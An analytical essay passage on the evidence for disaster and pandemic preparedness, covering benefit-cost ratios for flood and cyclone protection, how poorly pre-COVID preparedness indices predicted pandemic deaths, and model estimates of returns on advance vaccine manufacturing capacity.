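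An embankment on the Rohini river in northern India shows how much such omissions can matter. Mechler reports that researchers first calculated a benefit-cost ratio of about 4.6, using the official costs and a standard engineering analysis. Using the real cost of compensating landowners roughly halved it. Allowing for poor maintenance, which had let the embankment fail, lowered it to about 1.6. Including the harm the embankment did, such as waterlogging fields, lowered it to 1.0.

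More detailed study can also raise the estimated return. One analysis of St Lucia, in the Caribbean, found that protecting houses against wind returned only 20 to 25 cents for each dollar spent. Another looked at specific houses in specific places and found returns of up to $2.70.

Leaving avoided deaths out of the benefits usually makes protection look less worthwhile. Only 26 of Hugenbusch and Neumann's 117 cases included a value for human life, which ranged from $35,000 to $6 million. In Istanbul, researchers found that no method they considered for strengthening apartment blocks against earthquakes paid for itself until they counted the lives it would save.

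### Buildings, warnings and plans

Hugenbusch and Neumann compared physical structures, such as dikes and stronger buildings, with measures such as warning systems, training and land-use rules. About half of the structures had estimated returns at least partly below break-even, compared with 3 of the 32 other measures. In the drought studies, wells, pumps and dams never returned more than 4 to 1, while training and more varied crops often did far better.

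The FEMA grants show the opposite pattern. Physical projects returned 5.1 times their cost for floods and 4.7 times for wind, while planning returned 1.3 and 1.7. Planning did better only for earthquakes, at 2.5 compared with 1.4. This disagreement may be partly because the benefits of a plan are hard to measure. A raised house avoids a certain depth of water, but it is hard to tell what a risk assessment prevented. Mechler concludes that cost-benefit analysis suits physical works better than plans and training.

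Warnings have some of the highest benefit-cost ratios. Twelve studies of weather and flood-forecasting services all found benefits above costs, mostly by a factor of 3 to 6. The estimated ratio was 11.7 for an early-warning system in the Traisen basin in Austria and 4.6 for one in the Besòs basin in Spain. The highest figure, 559, comes from a study of warnings in Asia that did not discount future benefits.

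Warnings are cheap, but they depend on expensive infrastructure that calculations of their returns may leave out. A family that hears of a coming storm needs a road to leave by and somewhere safe to go. If the government has already paid for both, analysts can credit a new warning system with all the benefits that the road and shelter make possible. In a place with neither, the same system might achieve very little.

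### Bangladesh's cyclones

Bangladesh has one of the world's best-known records of reducing disaster deaths. After the cyclone of 1970, the government and the Red Crescent set up a programme of volunteers who warn coastal villages and help people leave. Over the following decades, the country also built coastal embankments and thousands of concrete shelters.

| Cyclone | Deaths in Bangladesh |
|---|---|
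| 1970 | At least 300,000 |
| 1991 | About 140,000 |
| Sidr, 2007 | About 3,400 |
| Bulbul, 2019 | Fewer than 20 |

The population roughly doubled between 1970 and 2007, so each person's risk of dying fell even faster than the number of deaths. The authorities moved 2.1 million people to safety for Bulbul, according to PreventionWeb.

But a comparison of storms decades apart cannot show how much warnings and shelters reduced deaths. The storms differed. Bulbul was much weaker than the others and came ashore in India first. Sidr was very strong, but it landed beside the Sundarbans, a mangrove forest that absorbs part of a storm's force. Bangladesh also grew richer over this period, with better roads, sturdier houses and far more telephones, so deaths would have fallen somewhat even without a cyclone programme.

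Comparing people within one storm avoids most of these problems. The epidemiologist Caryn Bern and colleagues surveyed 1,123 people after the 1991 cyclone. Nearly 22% of those who had not reached a brick or concrete building died, and everyone who had reached one survived. Those who reached one may have been fitter or lived nearer, but a difference this large is hard to explain unless the buildings protected people. The result also suggests why so many people died nearly two decades after the volunteer programme began. Warnings had gone out, but there were too few shelters.

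Comparing neighbouring countries gives a similar result. Six months after Sidr, Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar, which had no comparable system of warnings and shelters. Nargis was somewhat weaker than Sidr but left about 138,000 people dead or missing, roughly 40 times as many. Part of the difference arose because Nargis drove the sea across a low, crowded delta where people had little experience of such storms.

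The combined evidence that warnings and shelters saved many thousands of lives is strong, although nobody can give a precise number. It is better evidence for preparedness than most of the ratios, because it concerns what happened to people in real storms.

### Why the ratios cannot rank preparedness against prevention

Nearly all of these studies compare a measure with doing nothing and paying for the damage later, because no one can control the source of a cyclone or an earthquake. A ratio of 4 for a flood barrier therefore shows that the barrier is better than no barrier, but not whether the same money would do more good if spent on stopping a danger at its source.

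Hugenbusch and Neumann's comparison of "prevention" with "preparedness" is not the missing test, because their "prevention", like the UN's, leaves the hazard itself unchanged. It covers dikes, irrigation and land-use planning, while their "preparedness" covers warnings, shelters, building codes and emergency plans. They also report the result inconsistently, writing at one point that preparedness is more cost-efficient on average and in their conclusion that the two are equally efficient.

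A study of Angeles, a Philippine city at risk from floods and lahars (flows of volcanic mud), comes closer to a real comparison. It compared planting trees upstream, where the floods begin, with improving the river channel that carries them past the city. KC's *Cost Benefit Studies on Disaster Risk Reduction in Developing Countries* reports benefit-cost ratios of 30 for farming with rainforest trees, 14.7 for bamboo and 3.5 for the channel. Planting upstream had by far the highest ratios, even at a discount rate of 20%, which reduces the value of benefits from slow-growing trees.

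Yet the rainforest planting had the lowest net present value (total benefit minus total cost) of the three. A small project can have an excellent ratio and still leave most of the danger in place. For example, spending $1 million to save $30 million has a ratio of 30 and a net gain of $29 million, while spending $100 million to save $350 million has a ratio of 3.5 and a net gain of $250 million. A funder who could afford both should do both. A funder who had to choose would need to know how much each project could expand before its returns fell, which a single ratio does not show.

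Smallpox eradication shows how large the return on source prevention can be. At a 3% discount rate, its yearly savings, continued indefinitely, are worth more than 110 times what the campaign cost. That is far above the average return on disaster preparedness, but smallpox was one exceptional success, and a fair average would have to include eradication campaigns that failed.

The ratios are also averages over money already spent, whereas the rule for dividing a budget depends on the return on the next dollar. That return can be much lower than the average, as evidence from the Alps shows. All six landslide and avalanche studies that Hugenbusch and Neumann collected came from Switzerland and Austria, and their ratios were close to 1 or below it. Hugenbusch and Neumann attribute this to the high degree of protection already in these valleys, which means each further barrier costs more and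 adds less. They also found that returns are higher on average in poorer countries, where less protection is in place.

The studies give much better guidance on whether to pay before a disaster or after it. Paying before is usually cheaper for common hazards in places with little protection, and the typical return is about $2 to $5 per dollar spent after accounting for the probability of a disaster. Building stronger from the start is a particularly good investment, and so are warnings where people have somewhere to go.

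The evidence is weakest for rare catastrophes. Mechler notes that most people and governments find it too costly to protect themselves against events that happen less than about once in 500 years, and often plan little for them. Economists have few such projects to study, so an average based mostly on ordinary floods is a poor guide to the return on preparing for a disaster that has never happened.

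## What the pre-COVID preparedness rankings got wrong

COVID-19 gave researchers an unusual chance to test preparedness for a rare catastrophe, because experts had rated almost every country's readiness for an epidemic just before the pandemic began. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first out of 195 countries, with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom second, with 77.9. Yamey and Wenham note in *The U.S. and U.K. Were the Two Best Prepared Nations* that the ranking came 45 days before the first suspected case. By May 2023 the United States, with less than 5% of the world's population, had more than 15% of officially reported COVID-19 deaths.

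If the ratings measured preparedness accurately, and preparedness worked, high-scoring countries should have lost fewer people. Researchers have tested this many times. Some found that high scorers did worse, some that they did no better, and some that they did better. Understanding why these results differ is useful, partly because people have proposed similar indices for AI.

### How the experts scored countries

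The Nuclear Threat Initiative (a security nonprofit), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit produced the index. They scored each country from 0 to 100 in six categories. Five cover preventing pathogens from emerging or escaping, detecting outbreaks, responding quickly, treating the sick and following international norms. The sixth, the "risk environment", covers background conditions such as political stability, inequality and infrastructure. The categories rest on 37 indicators, which combine 96 narrower measures (Headley, Kim and Tozan, 2025, *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*). In 2021 the makers adopted a method that averages the components with equal weight.

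The prevention category mixes prevention at the source (laboratory safety and the control of animal diseases) with preparedness (childhood immunisation). COVID-19 could test only preparedness, because good laboratory safety in Britain, for example, could not have stopped a virus that emerged in China.

The WHO launched the older Joint External Evaluation after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16. Governments volunteer for it, and outside experts assess each country's capacities together with its own officials. They score 49 indicators in 19 areas from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity), and the average across the 96 countries studied was 2.70 (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases*). The evaluation was meant to find gaps that governments could then fix, and more than 60 countries went on to write national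 plans.

The index's makers worried that the WHO's scores were hard to compare, because countries chose whether to take part and helped to assess themselves, so they scored every country from public documents. But this method gives no points for a capacity that nobody has written up, and it can give points for a published plan even if the plan wouldn't work.

Averaging is also misleading when capacities depend on one another. Suppose a country's health workers can find 90% of infected people and trace 90% of their contacts, but only 20% of those contacts agree to stay at home. The average is 67%, yet the country would isolate only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 16%, of the contacts it needs to reach. Perfect detection and tracing would raise this to 20%. Persuading 40% of contacts to stay at home, with no other improvement, would raise it to 32%.

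### Why prepared countries seemed to do worse

Early studies compared the scores with the cases and deaths that governments reported. Kaiser, Chen and Gluckman (2021), in *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*, found that the ranking was roughly the reverse of what happened, with the countries predicted to do best among the hardest hit. The Joint External Evaluation predicted outcomes no better. The United States scored 82% on it in 2016 and Bangladesh 46%, but the United States had four times as many reported deaths per million people.

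Reported deaths depend heavily on how well a country counts. Suppose two countries of equal size each lose 10,000 people, and one records 90% of the deaths while the other records 10%. The first appears to have had nine times as many deaths. Undercounting can be this severe. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) cites a post-mortem study in Zambia that found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. The index awards points for laboratories and disease surveillance, so it partly measures a country's ability to detect deaths.

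Lee and colleagues found that countries with higher evaluation scores reported more infections per million people, but the scores had no clear link with the share of confirmed cases that ended in death. They think the better-prepared countries were probably testing and reporting more.

Differences in how deaths are counted should matter less within one country. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) compared two preparedness indices with mortality in all 50 US states and the District of Columbia during 2020. In the first of three periods, states that scored higher on either index had more reported deaths. In the second, higher scores on one index were associated with lower excess mortality (deaths above the number expected in normal times). The study found no other significant associations, so under-reporting in poor countries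 cannot be the whole reason preparedness scores predicted so little.

Age is the other large distortion. COVID-19 killed old people far more often than young ones, and high-scoring countries are mostly rich, with older populations. A country with an older population could handle the epidemic better than one with a younger population and still have more deaths.

### What the Lancet study found about trust

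Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) tried to remove these distortions in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a *Lancet* study of 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which corrects official figures for under-reporting. They analysed infections per person and the infection-fatality ratio (the share of infected people who die) separately, because stopping the spread of a virus and keeping patients alive take different capacities.

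They then estimated each country's figures assuming average values for conditions that a government cannot quickly change. These included season, altitude, population density and income for infections, and age, body weight, smoking and income for fatality. Portugal's fatality ratio was about 16.6 deaths per 1,000 infections and Singapore's about 0.5. Across all countries, age structure alone accounted for 47% of the variation in this ratio.

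After these adjustments, neither the Global Health Security Index nor the Joint External Evaluation was meaningfully associated with infection or fatality rates. The separate components for prevention, detection and response weren't either. Measures of health care, such as hospital beds and health spending, were not associated with better results. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored low on preparedness but had low adjusted infection and fatality rates.

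Trust predicted infections much better than the preparedness rankings did. Infections were lower in countries where more people trusted the government, in those where more people agreed that "most people can be trusted", and in those with less corruption. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that if every country had had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, the world would have had about 13% fewer infections. For trust in other people, the figure was 40%, with an uncertainty range of 24% to 51%.

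Those two figures hold only if trust caused the difference, which a comparison of countries cannot establish. Trust between people tends to be low where inequality and corruption are high, and any of the three could be responsible. But the data are consistent with trust having an effect. Higher trust was associated with fewer infections but not with a lower fatality ratio, as one would expect if trust makes people more willing to keep their distance from others. Among richer countries, where vaccines were available, more trusting populations also had higher vaccination rates.

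The null result for preparedness also deserves some caution. About 61% of the variation in infections was unexplained, and some estimates were very rough, such as Afghanistan's 988 infections per 1,000 people (range 507 to 1,111). Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted the outcomes, but not the preparedness scores, for income. Because high scorers are mostly rich, this pushes any apparent effect of preparedness towards zero, though it should not hide a strong one. Testing infections and fatality ratios separately can also make modest benefits harder to detect. A country with 10% fewer infections and a 10% lower fatality ratio has 19% fewer deaths, but separate tests could miss both improvements.

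### General state capacity

In *Is It Possible to Prepare for a Pandemic?* (2022), the economists Robert Omberg and Alex Tabarrok used the detailed components of the Global Health Security Index to look for investments that had reduced infections, deaths or excess deaths, or had shortened the pandemic. They found almost none. General state capacity, meaning a government's overall ability to carry out its decisions, was one of the few things that seemed to help.

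Omberg and Tabarrok disagree with Bollyky and colleagues about trust, finding that neither a lack of trust nor individualism explained why the United States did badly compared with other countries. Bollyky and colleagues found no significant link between COVID-19 results and their measure of government effectiveness, which is close to what Omberg and Tabarrok mean by state capacity. Both teams think a society's qualities mattered more than its epidemic plans, but they disagree on which qualities.

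Omberg and Tabarrok offer two explanations for their result. The index may have measured the wrong things, or preparedness may be a global public good, so that much of its benefit goes to other countries. The second possibility is a serious problem for every study that compares countries. If American research speeds up a vaccine that then saves lives in Chile and Vietnam, American preparedness becomes more valuable but looks less effective, because the gap between the United States and other countries narrows.

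### What age adjustment changed

Ledesma and colleagues used IHME's estimates too, and came to the opposite conclusion. They took the excess deaths of 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. They then calculated how many deaths each country would have had if its people had died at American rates for their age, and divided the first number by the second:

ratio = excess deaths / sum over age groups of (US COVID-19 death rate × number of people)

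A ratio of 2 means a country had twice as many deaths as American rates would have produced in a population with its age structure. Suppose the reference country lost 50 of every 100,000 people under 65 and 1,500 of every 100,000 over 65, and two other countries each had 200 excess deaths per 100,000 people.

| | Younger country | Older country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people over 65 | 3% | 20% |
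| Expected deaths per 100,000 | 94 | 340 |
| Actual excess deaths per 100,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Ratio | 2.1 | 0.6 |

The two countries look identical until the adjustment, which shows that the younger one did more than three times worse.

Before adjusting for age, Ledesma and colleagues found a correlation of +0.11 between index scores and excess deaths, weak enough to be chance. (A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) After the adjustment it was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality. Because both calculations used excess deaths, the age adjustment accounts for the whole change.

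A correlation of −0.39 implies that the index explains about 15% of the variation between countries. After adjustment for national income, a score 5 points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. On that estimate, a country scoring 20 points higher than another with the same national income would have a ratio about 0.84 lower, nearly half the world average of 1.79.

The parts of the index differed greatly in how well they predicted mortality:

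| What the index scored | Correlation with age-adjusted excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Risk environment (whole category) | −0.59 |
| Adequate infrastructure | −0.52 |
| Capacity of hospitals and clinics | −0.41 |
| Access to communications | −0.40 |
| Overall score | −0.39 |
| Emergency planning | −0.27 |
| Laboratory systems | −0.14 |
| Practising response plans | −0.12 |
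| Real-time surveillance | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 |

Political and social conditions correlated most strongly with deaths, while the items people usually associate with preparedness, such as laboratories, surveillance and drills, correlated most weakly. The correlation for emergency operations was near zero, so a country's score on that indicator was almost no help in predicting how many people it would lose. Emergency operations may still be useful, because the indicator is crude and a crude measure of something useful will also correlate weakly.

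Adjusting for income further weakens the evidence for the practical items. Ledesma and colleagues tested 57 measures, so they required a p-value below 0.0009 to limit chance findings. With that adjustment, the overall score narrowly missed the threshold, at 0.0015. The only measure outside the risk environment category that passed was having agreements with neighbouring countries on health emergencies. The others that passed were the category as a whole and, within it, government effectiveness, political and security risk, socioeconomic resilience, social inclusion and inequality.

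Ledesma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that preparing for pandemics reduces deaths, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Higher scores in the prevention category correlated with lower mortality (−0.32), but much of that category concerns stopping new pathogens from emerging, which could not have protected a country against a virus from abroad. Ledesma and colleagues suggest that preventing other outbreaks left hospitals freer to deal with COVID-19. It seems at least as likely that countries with good laboratory safety rules had fewer deaths because they are well run in other ways.

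### Three estimates of the same deaths

The result also depends on which estimate of excess deaths is used. With IHME's estimates, an overall index score five points higher was associated with a change in the ratio of −0.21. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with estimates from the WHO and *The Economist*, the changes were +0.07 and +0.01, neither clearly different from zero. Only the risk environment category was still associated with lower mortality.

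All three groups had to rely on statistical models for almost every country in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, because direct counts of deaths are scarce there. For countries that scored below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times as high as the WHO's. If IHME is right, low-scoring countries had very high death rates and the index looks like a good predictor, but if the WHO is right, they did much better and the index looks irrelevant.

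Ledesma and colleagues prefer IHME's figures because the other two follow reported deaths more closely, and reported deaths are least reliable where preparedness is lowest. The Zambian evidence supports their view. But if a model predicts a poor country's deaths from features such as its income or the quality of its health care, an index that measures similar features will match the predictions even if it is unrelated to the true number of deaths.

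The age adjustment has a similar weakness. Ledesma and colleagues tried 21 other reference countries and got almost identical ratios, but all of them were in Europe, North America or north-east Asia. In poorer countries the risk of death seems to rise less steeply with age. Using a country with that pattern as the reference would raise the number of deaths expected in young populations and probably make low-scoring countries look less bad.

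Three of the paper's eight authors worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative and two more at Brown University's School of Public Health, both of which have helped to construct the index. The authors declared no competing interests. They published the checks that undermine their main result, which counts in their favour, but independent confirmation would matter more than usual here.

### Countries surrounded by sea

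Some of that confirmation comes from New Zealand. In *Global Health Security Index Scores are associated with Covid-19 Pandemic Health*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson (2024) suspected that islands were distorting the comparison between index scores and pandemic outcomes. Many small islands score badly on the index, yet they could close their borders and keep the virus out. In the study's first version, islands averaged 59 age-adjusted excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 193 in other countries, although the islands' average score was about 5 points lower.

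Analysing island and non-island countries separately strengthened the link between higher scores and lower mortality in non-island countries, where the correlation was −0.53, but left a correlation statistically indistinguishable from zero for islands. The summary of the published study by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, covers 142 non-island and 47 island jurisdictions, and reports that 10 more points on the index predicted 26.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 in the non-island group. The first version of the study had linked higher scores to faster economic growth during the pandemic, but that finding did not hold up in the published version.

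Boyd and colleagues have no stake in the index, so their support for it is useful. However, their mortality figures come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which IHME leads, so their work does not settle whether the index would predict mortality as measured by the WHO.

Boyd and colleagues also found fault with an indicator that gives more points to countries that have not restricted trade or travel because of disease, in keeping with international rules that discourage such restrictions. Among mainland countries, those with more points on this indicator had more deaths. The researchers want a future edition of the index to score a country's ability to keep a pathogen out altogether.

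Adding the ability to keep a virus out would change what the index measures, because exclusion lowers the chance that a country has an epidemic, while hospitals and contact tracing lower the damage if it does. The islands' record suggests that, where exclusion is possible, it can protect people better than doing well on everything else the index measures. But few mainland countries could fully copy the islands' approach, and an island that has kept a virus out still needs vaccines before it can reopen safely.

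### Other measures of success

Preparedness might also affect outcomes other than COVID-19 deaths, and the index had passed an easier test before the pandemic. The share of deaths due to communicable diseases was 4.8% lower for each additional 10 points on the index, according to an analysis reported by New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre (PHCC). Lee and colleagues likewise found that countries with higher Joint External Evaluation scores had fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia, less malaria, and more children with a second dose of measles vaccine. But they adjusted only for population age and urbanisation, not for income, and rich countries have less malaria for many reasons besides preparedness.

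Headley and colleagues used a better method. They compared how routine childhood vaccination coverage changed in high-scoring and low-scoring countries, using data on 191 countries from 2015 to 2022. Vaccination coverage shows whether a health system can keep working during a shock, and governments have reported it to the WHO and UNICEF in a standard form for decades. Comparing changes in coverage removes any fixed difference between the two groups, so a country gets no credit for having always vaccinated more children. They also removed the index's own vaccination indicator from the scores to avoid comparing vaccination with itself.

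| | Coverage 2015–19 | Coverage 2021 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 countries scoring 57 or more | 92.9% | 92.2% | 0.7 points |
| 169 countries scoring less than 57 | 86.3% | 82.2% | 4.1 points |

High scorers lost 3.4 percentage points less. After adjusting for income group and region, Headley and colleagues estimated the protective effect at 1.2 points in 2021 and 0.9 points on average over 2020–22. Income and region therefore accounted for most of the difference.

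This is some of the best evidence that the index measures something real, but it has two weaknesses. Headley and colleagues tested every possible cutoff from 0 to 100 and reported the lowest one that showed a benefit, which makes a chance result more likely. Also, 19 of the 22 countries above that cutoff were high-income, and none were in Africa. The study does not show what a government with 30 points would gain by reaching 40.

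The 2026 review *No Place to Hide?* finds many studies that link parts of health security, including hospital beds, health workers, testing, shared data and vaccination programmes, to better pandemic results. It was not designed as a systematic review of health systems, so the number of favourable studies is weaker evidence than it looks. Many of these studies also compare countries, so they have the same problems with age, income and uncounted deaths.

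### The American exception

The United States did much worse than its rank suggested, whichever figures one uses. Ledesma and colleagues found that 40 of the 57 high-income countries in their study had lower age-adjusted mortality. In *Why Did the Best Prepared Country in the World Fare So Poorly*, Nuzzo and Ledesma (2023) call the United States a clear outlier, with mortality more than eight times what they would have expected. Nuzzo had helped to develop the index, so this account of its most embarrassing case comes partly from its own developers.

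Their main explanation is that the United States had capacities that it did not use. It had a huge network of good laboratories but was slow to set up testing, partly because rules kept the laboratories from acting quickly. As a result, the virus spread undetected in the early weeks. Even after tests became available, patients often waited too long for results. The country was also late to expand the genetic sequencing that identifies new variants. The federal government had no national database of which schools were closed, even while Americans argued about whether closing them slowed the virus.

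Politics made this worse. Republicans and Democrats both supported the health agencies at first, but support then fell in both parties. It fell further among Republicans, who also became less likely to follow health advice. Nuzzo and Ledesma do not know whether the public lost faith first or political leaders lost interest first. If the public lost faith first, officials need better plans for keeping its support, but if political leaders lost interest first, they need better training for emergencies.

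Some American capacity had also been weaker than it appeared. Local health departments had lost more than 55,000 jobs to cuts in state budgets. The United States ranked 38th of 60 high-income countries for doctors per person, 40th for hospital beds, and 175th in the world for access to health care. Experts could see much of this before 2020, but the country's overall first-place ranking obscured it because strengths elsewhere raised the average.

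Ledesma and colleagues contrast the American response with those of New Zealand, Australia and Iceland, where they credit strong, fast and coordinated leadership for some of the lowest mortality. All three are islands, which probably explains part of their low mortality. South Korea would be a fairer comparison in some ways, but it too has no land border that people can freely cross.

Nuzzo and Ledesma call their conclusions only suggestive, because nobody outside the government knows what choices and shortages its officials faced. They want Congress to order a bipartisan inquiry like the one that followed the 11 September 2001 attacks.

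### Whether prediction is a fair test

The index's makers have never claimed that it forecasts deaths. In April 2020 they published a reply, conceding in its title that the United States led the world by score and "not by response". Ledesma and colleagues describe the index as an inventory of a country's resources and plans. The GHS Index team's 2021 study of whether the 2019 edition had contained the right information highlighted social, political and governance conditions.

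Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, defend both assessments. They object that most of the critical studies judge countries on total cases or deaths by a fixed date, which is a simple measure of a complicated event. The choice of date can change the result. For example, a country that held the virus back until its old people had been vaccinated, and then reopened, would look much better on infections in mid-2021 than one that never tried. Two years later it might have had as many infections as the other country, but far fewer deaths.

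A low correlation with one pandemic does not make an assessment worthless. The Joint External Evaluation can show a health ministry that it has no means of moving samples to a laboratory, and fixing this is useful whether or not it improves the country's international ranking. COVID-19 was also only one kind of epidemic, and laboratories and isolation wards might matter more against a disease like Ebola, which spreads mainly from people who are visibly ill.

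But an inventory is useful only if its items help in an emergency. If buildings with more fire equipment burned just as badly as those with less, their owners would want to know whether the equipment worked. The makers also published an overall score and a ranking, which encourage comparisons between countries. Stoto and colleagues report that some critics want assessments to concentrate on how organisations perform under stress, including where coordination and decisions might break down. This seems the better response to the American case, where the country had the equipment but made decisions late.

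### What failed

The finding that prepared countries did worse came from studies that took poor outcome data at face value. They used reported cases and deaths, which well-equipped countries count more fully, and did not adjust for age. The studies described here that use excess deaths and adjust for age do not find that high scorers did significantly worse. The opposite finding, that prepared countries did better, remains in doubt because estimates of deaths in the poorest countries differ by a factor of two or three. No statistical method can determine whether preparedness saved lives there while the estimates are that far apart.

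The index was poorly designed. It gave drills, laboratories and political conditions similar weight in an average, although political conditions were by far the best predictor and the others may be of little use without them. It rewarded countries for keeping their borders open. It also mixed prevention at the source with preparedness, which makes it unsuitable for comparing the two.

It is harder to judge how much of the rest came from countries failing to use the capacities they had. The American record gives good reason to think that delays and political conflict increased the number of deaths. But anyone can use this explanation to defend the rankings whatever happens, by crediting preparedness when high scorers do well and blaming a failure to use it when they do badly. A useful measure of preparedness has to include the likelihood that a government will use its capacities in time. By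 that standard the United States was never the best-prepared country, and the mistake in 2019 was to treat having a capacity as nearly the same as being ready to use it.

Funders should also be careful about estimating returns on spending from these correlations. They come from comparing countries that differ in many ways, not from measuring what changed after a country spent a given sum. The strongest predictors, such as effective government and social inclusion, are also the hardest to improve with a grant. Laboratories and surveillance networks are much easier to fund, but the evidence that they reduced COVID-19 deaths by themselves is weak. They may still be worth funding in countries whose governments can act on what they detect.

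## What advance spending on pandemics returns

Country scores do not show what a given sum of money buys. Economists have tried to estimate this for one purchase, the capacity to make vaccines quickly. Vaccines suit this kind of study because trials can show whether they work and researchers can count the doses a factory makes. Estimating how much harm the world would have suffered if the doses had come later is much harder and always depends on a model.

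### Paying for factories before the vaccine is approved

Companies normally wait for trial results before building production lines, because about 70% of vaccine programmes fail in trials. In a pandemic that caution is expensive. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, put the toll of COVID-19 in January 2021 at 300,000 deaths and about $500 billion of lost output a month. They wanted governments to pay for production lines "at risk", meaning before anyone knew which vaccines would work. They compared what governments had done with what their model recommended:

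| At-risk investment, worldwide | Capacity for vaccines that succeeded (courses a year) | Forecast end of vaccination | Benefit over no at-risk investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | September 2022 | |
| Actual | 3.75 billion | June 2022 | $1.6 trillion |
| Recommended | 7.12 billion | October 2021 | $2.7 trillion |

These figures don't depend on how often pandemics happen, because this one was already under way. The returns varied with income. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, a later chapter by Glennerster, Che and colleagues on the same model, estimates that the best portfolio for a high-income country would have cost $144 a person and brought benefits of $699, nearly 5 to 1. For a middle-income country, it would have cost $20 and brought benefits of $41, or 2 to 1. Alex Tabarrok, one of the economists involved, recalls in Marginal Revolution's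 *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021) that the team advised rich countries to spend $100 billion or more in total and met "sticker shock" everywhere.

The forecasts assumed that people would take the doses. Ahuja and colleagues expected the United States to finish vaccinating by July 2021, but only about half of Americans were fully vaccinated at the end of that month. Doses had been plentiful since spring, so more factories would have done little to vaccinate the rest. In poorer countries, supply was the main obstacle. Nine months after regulators approved the first vaccines, only 8% of people in Africa had received one.

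### Keeping spare capacity for the next pandemic

Factories take time to build, so some of the same economists asked what it would be worth to build them before a pandemic starts. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) considered a programme that would let the world vaccinate 70% of its population within six months of needing to. They estimated that it would cost $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year to maintain.

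They used epidemics since 1600 to estimate how much rarer large ones are than small ones, and the past 20 years to estimate how often epidemics begin. They valued each death at $1.3 million and added lost output and lost schooling. The expected loss from pandemics came to $712 billion a year, nearly three-quarters of it from deaths. (In Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022), in *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness*, an earlier presentation, the figure was $800 billion.)

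They compared the programme with what governments would otherwise do, rushing to build factories once a pandemic begins. Building in advance would finish vaccination about seven months sooner. In present value, it would cost $35 billion more than waiting and avert $539 billion more harm, for a net gain of $504 billion and a benefit-cost ratio of about 15. They then changed their assumptions one at a time.

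| Changed assumption | Net gain over waiting |
|---|---|
| None | $504 billion |
| Pandemics half as frequent | $293 billion |
| Pandemics twice as frequent | $749 billion |
| Vaccines can prevent 30% of the remaining harm, not 50% | $288 billion |
| Discount rate of 6%, not 4% | $328 billion |
| Discount rate of 2% | $1,045 billion |
| No upper limit on severity short of extinction | $1,255 billion |

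The gain remains after every change, and Glennerster and colleagues found that pandemics would have to be 20 times rarer before waiting was better. That margin is reassuring because experts disagree widely about how often pandemics occur. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that one as severe as COVID-19 occurs once in 105 years, while the chapter cites another team's estimate of three a century. The 105-year estimate also assumes a low toll for COVID-19, equivalent to about 7.6 million deaths over three years, although the same paper lists 21.3 million. With the higher toll, the formula gives about once in 215 years.

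The benefit-cost ratio of 15 is less secure than the net gain. Glennerster and colleagues assume that, between pandemics, owners could rent out the spare factories for routine vaccines and recover 70% of the cost. But the programme would add capacity for 24 billion courses a year, and the world used fewer than 6 billion doses of all vaccines in 2019. If nobody rented the factories, the extra cost under their formula would be about $138 billion instead of $35 billion, and the ratio would fall to about 4. If pandemics were also half as frequent and vaccines could prevent only 30% of the remaining harm, the programme would be only just worthwhile, since it would cost about $155 billion and avert about $200 billion of harm.

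Two other assumptions favour the programme. The model gives an 80% chance that at least one vaccine succeeds, but four decades of research have not produced one for HIV, which has killed more than 40 million people. The model also treats a pandemic as over once 70% of people are vaccinated. The COVID-19 pandemic did not end at that point, because protection against infection faded and new variants spread.

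Unlike most studies of disaster spending, this one gives some idea of what the next dollar would buy.

| Spending up front | Net gain over waiting | Gain from each extra $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $303 billion | $101 billion |
| $60 billion | $504 billion | $67 billion |
| $113 billion | $705 billion | $38 billion |

Returns fall by more than half over this range but stay high. A country would also gain by acting alone, because having its own factories would let it get vaccines first. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the net gain would be $61 billion for the United States and $15 billion for Brazil. Governments therefore have a stronger selfish reason to pay for vaccine capacity than for spillover prevention.

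### What earlier research bought

The first approved COVID-19 vaccine arrived 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, according to *Pandemic preparedness and response*, a survey of experts. It came so fast partly because researchers had studied related viruses for years. Scientists working on MERS, another coronavirus disease, had already learned to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that best provokes antibodies. Researchers had also developed the mRNA method, which gives the body instructions for making such a protein. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health chose their vaccine's design within days of seeing the sequence and injected the first volunteer in March 2020.

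The US government spent $337 million before the pandemic on research that led directly to the mRNA vaccines, according to a 2023 study in the *BMJ* by Hussain Lalani and colleagues. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that getting access to 1.5 billion courses a year three months earlier is worth $1.3 trillion. If the research saved even that much time, each dollar spent returned thousands. But as with smallpox, this is the return on one success. Nobody has calculated an average that includes vaccines that failed and research on viruses that never caused a pandemic.

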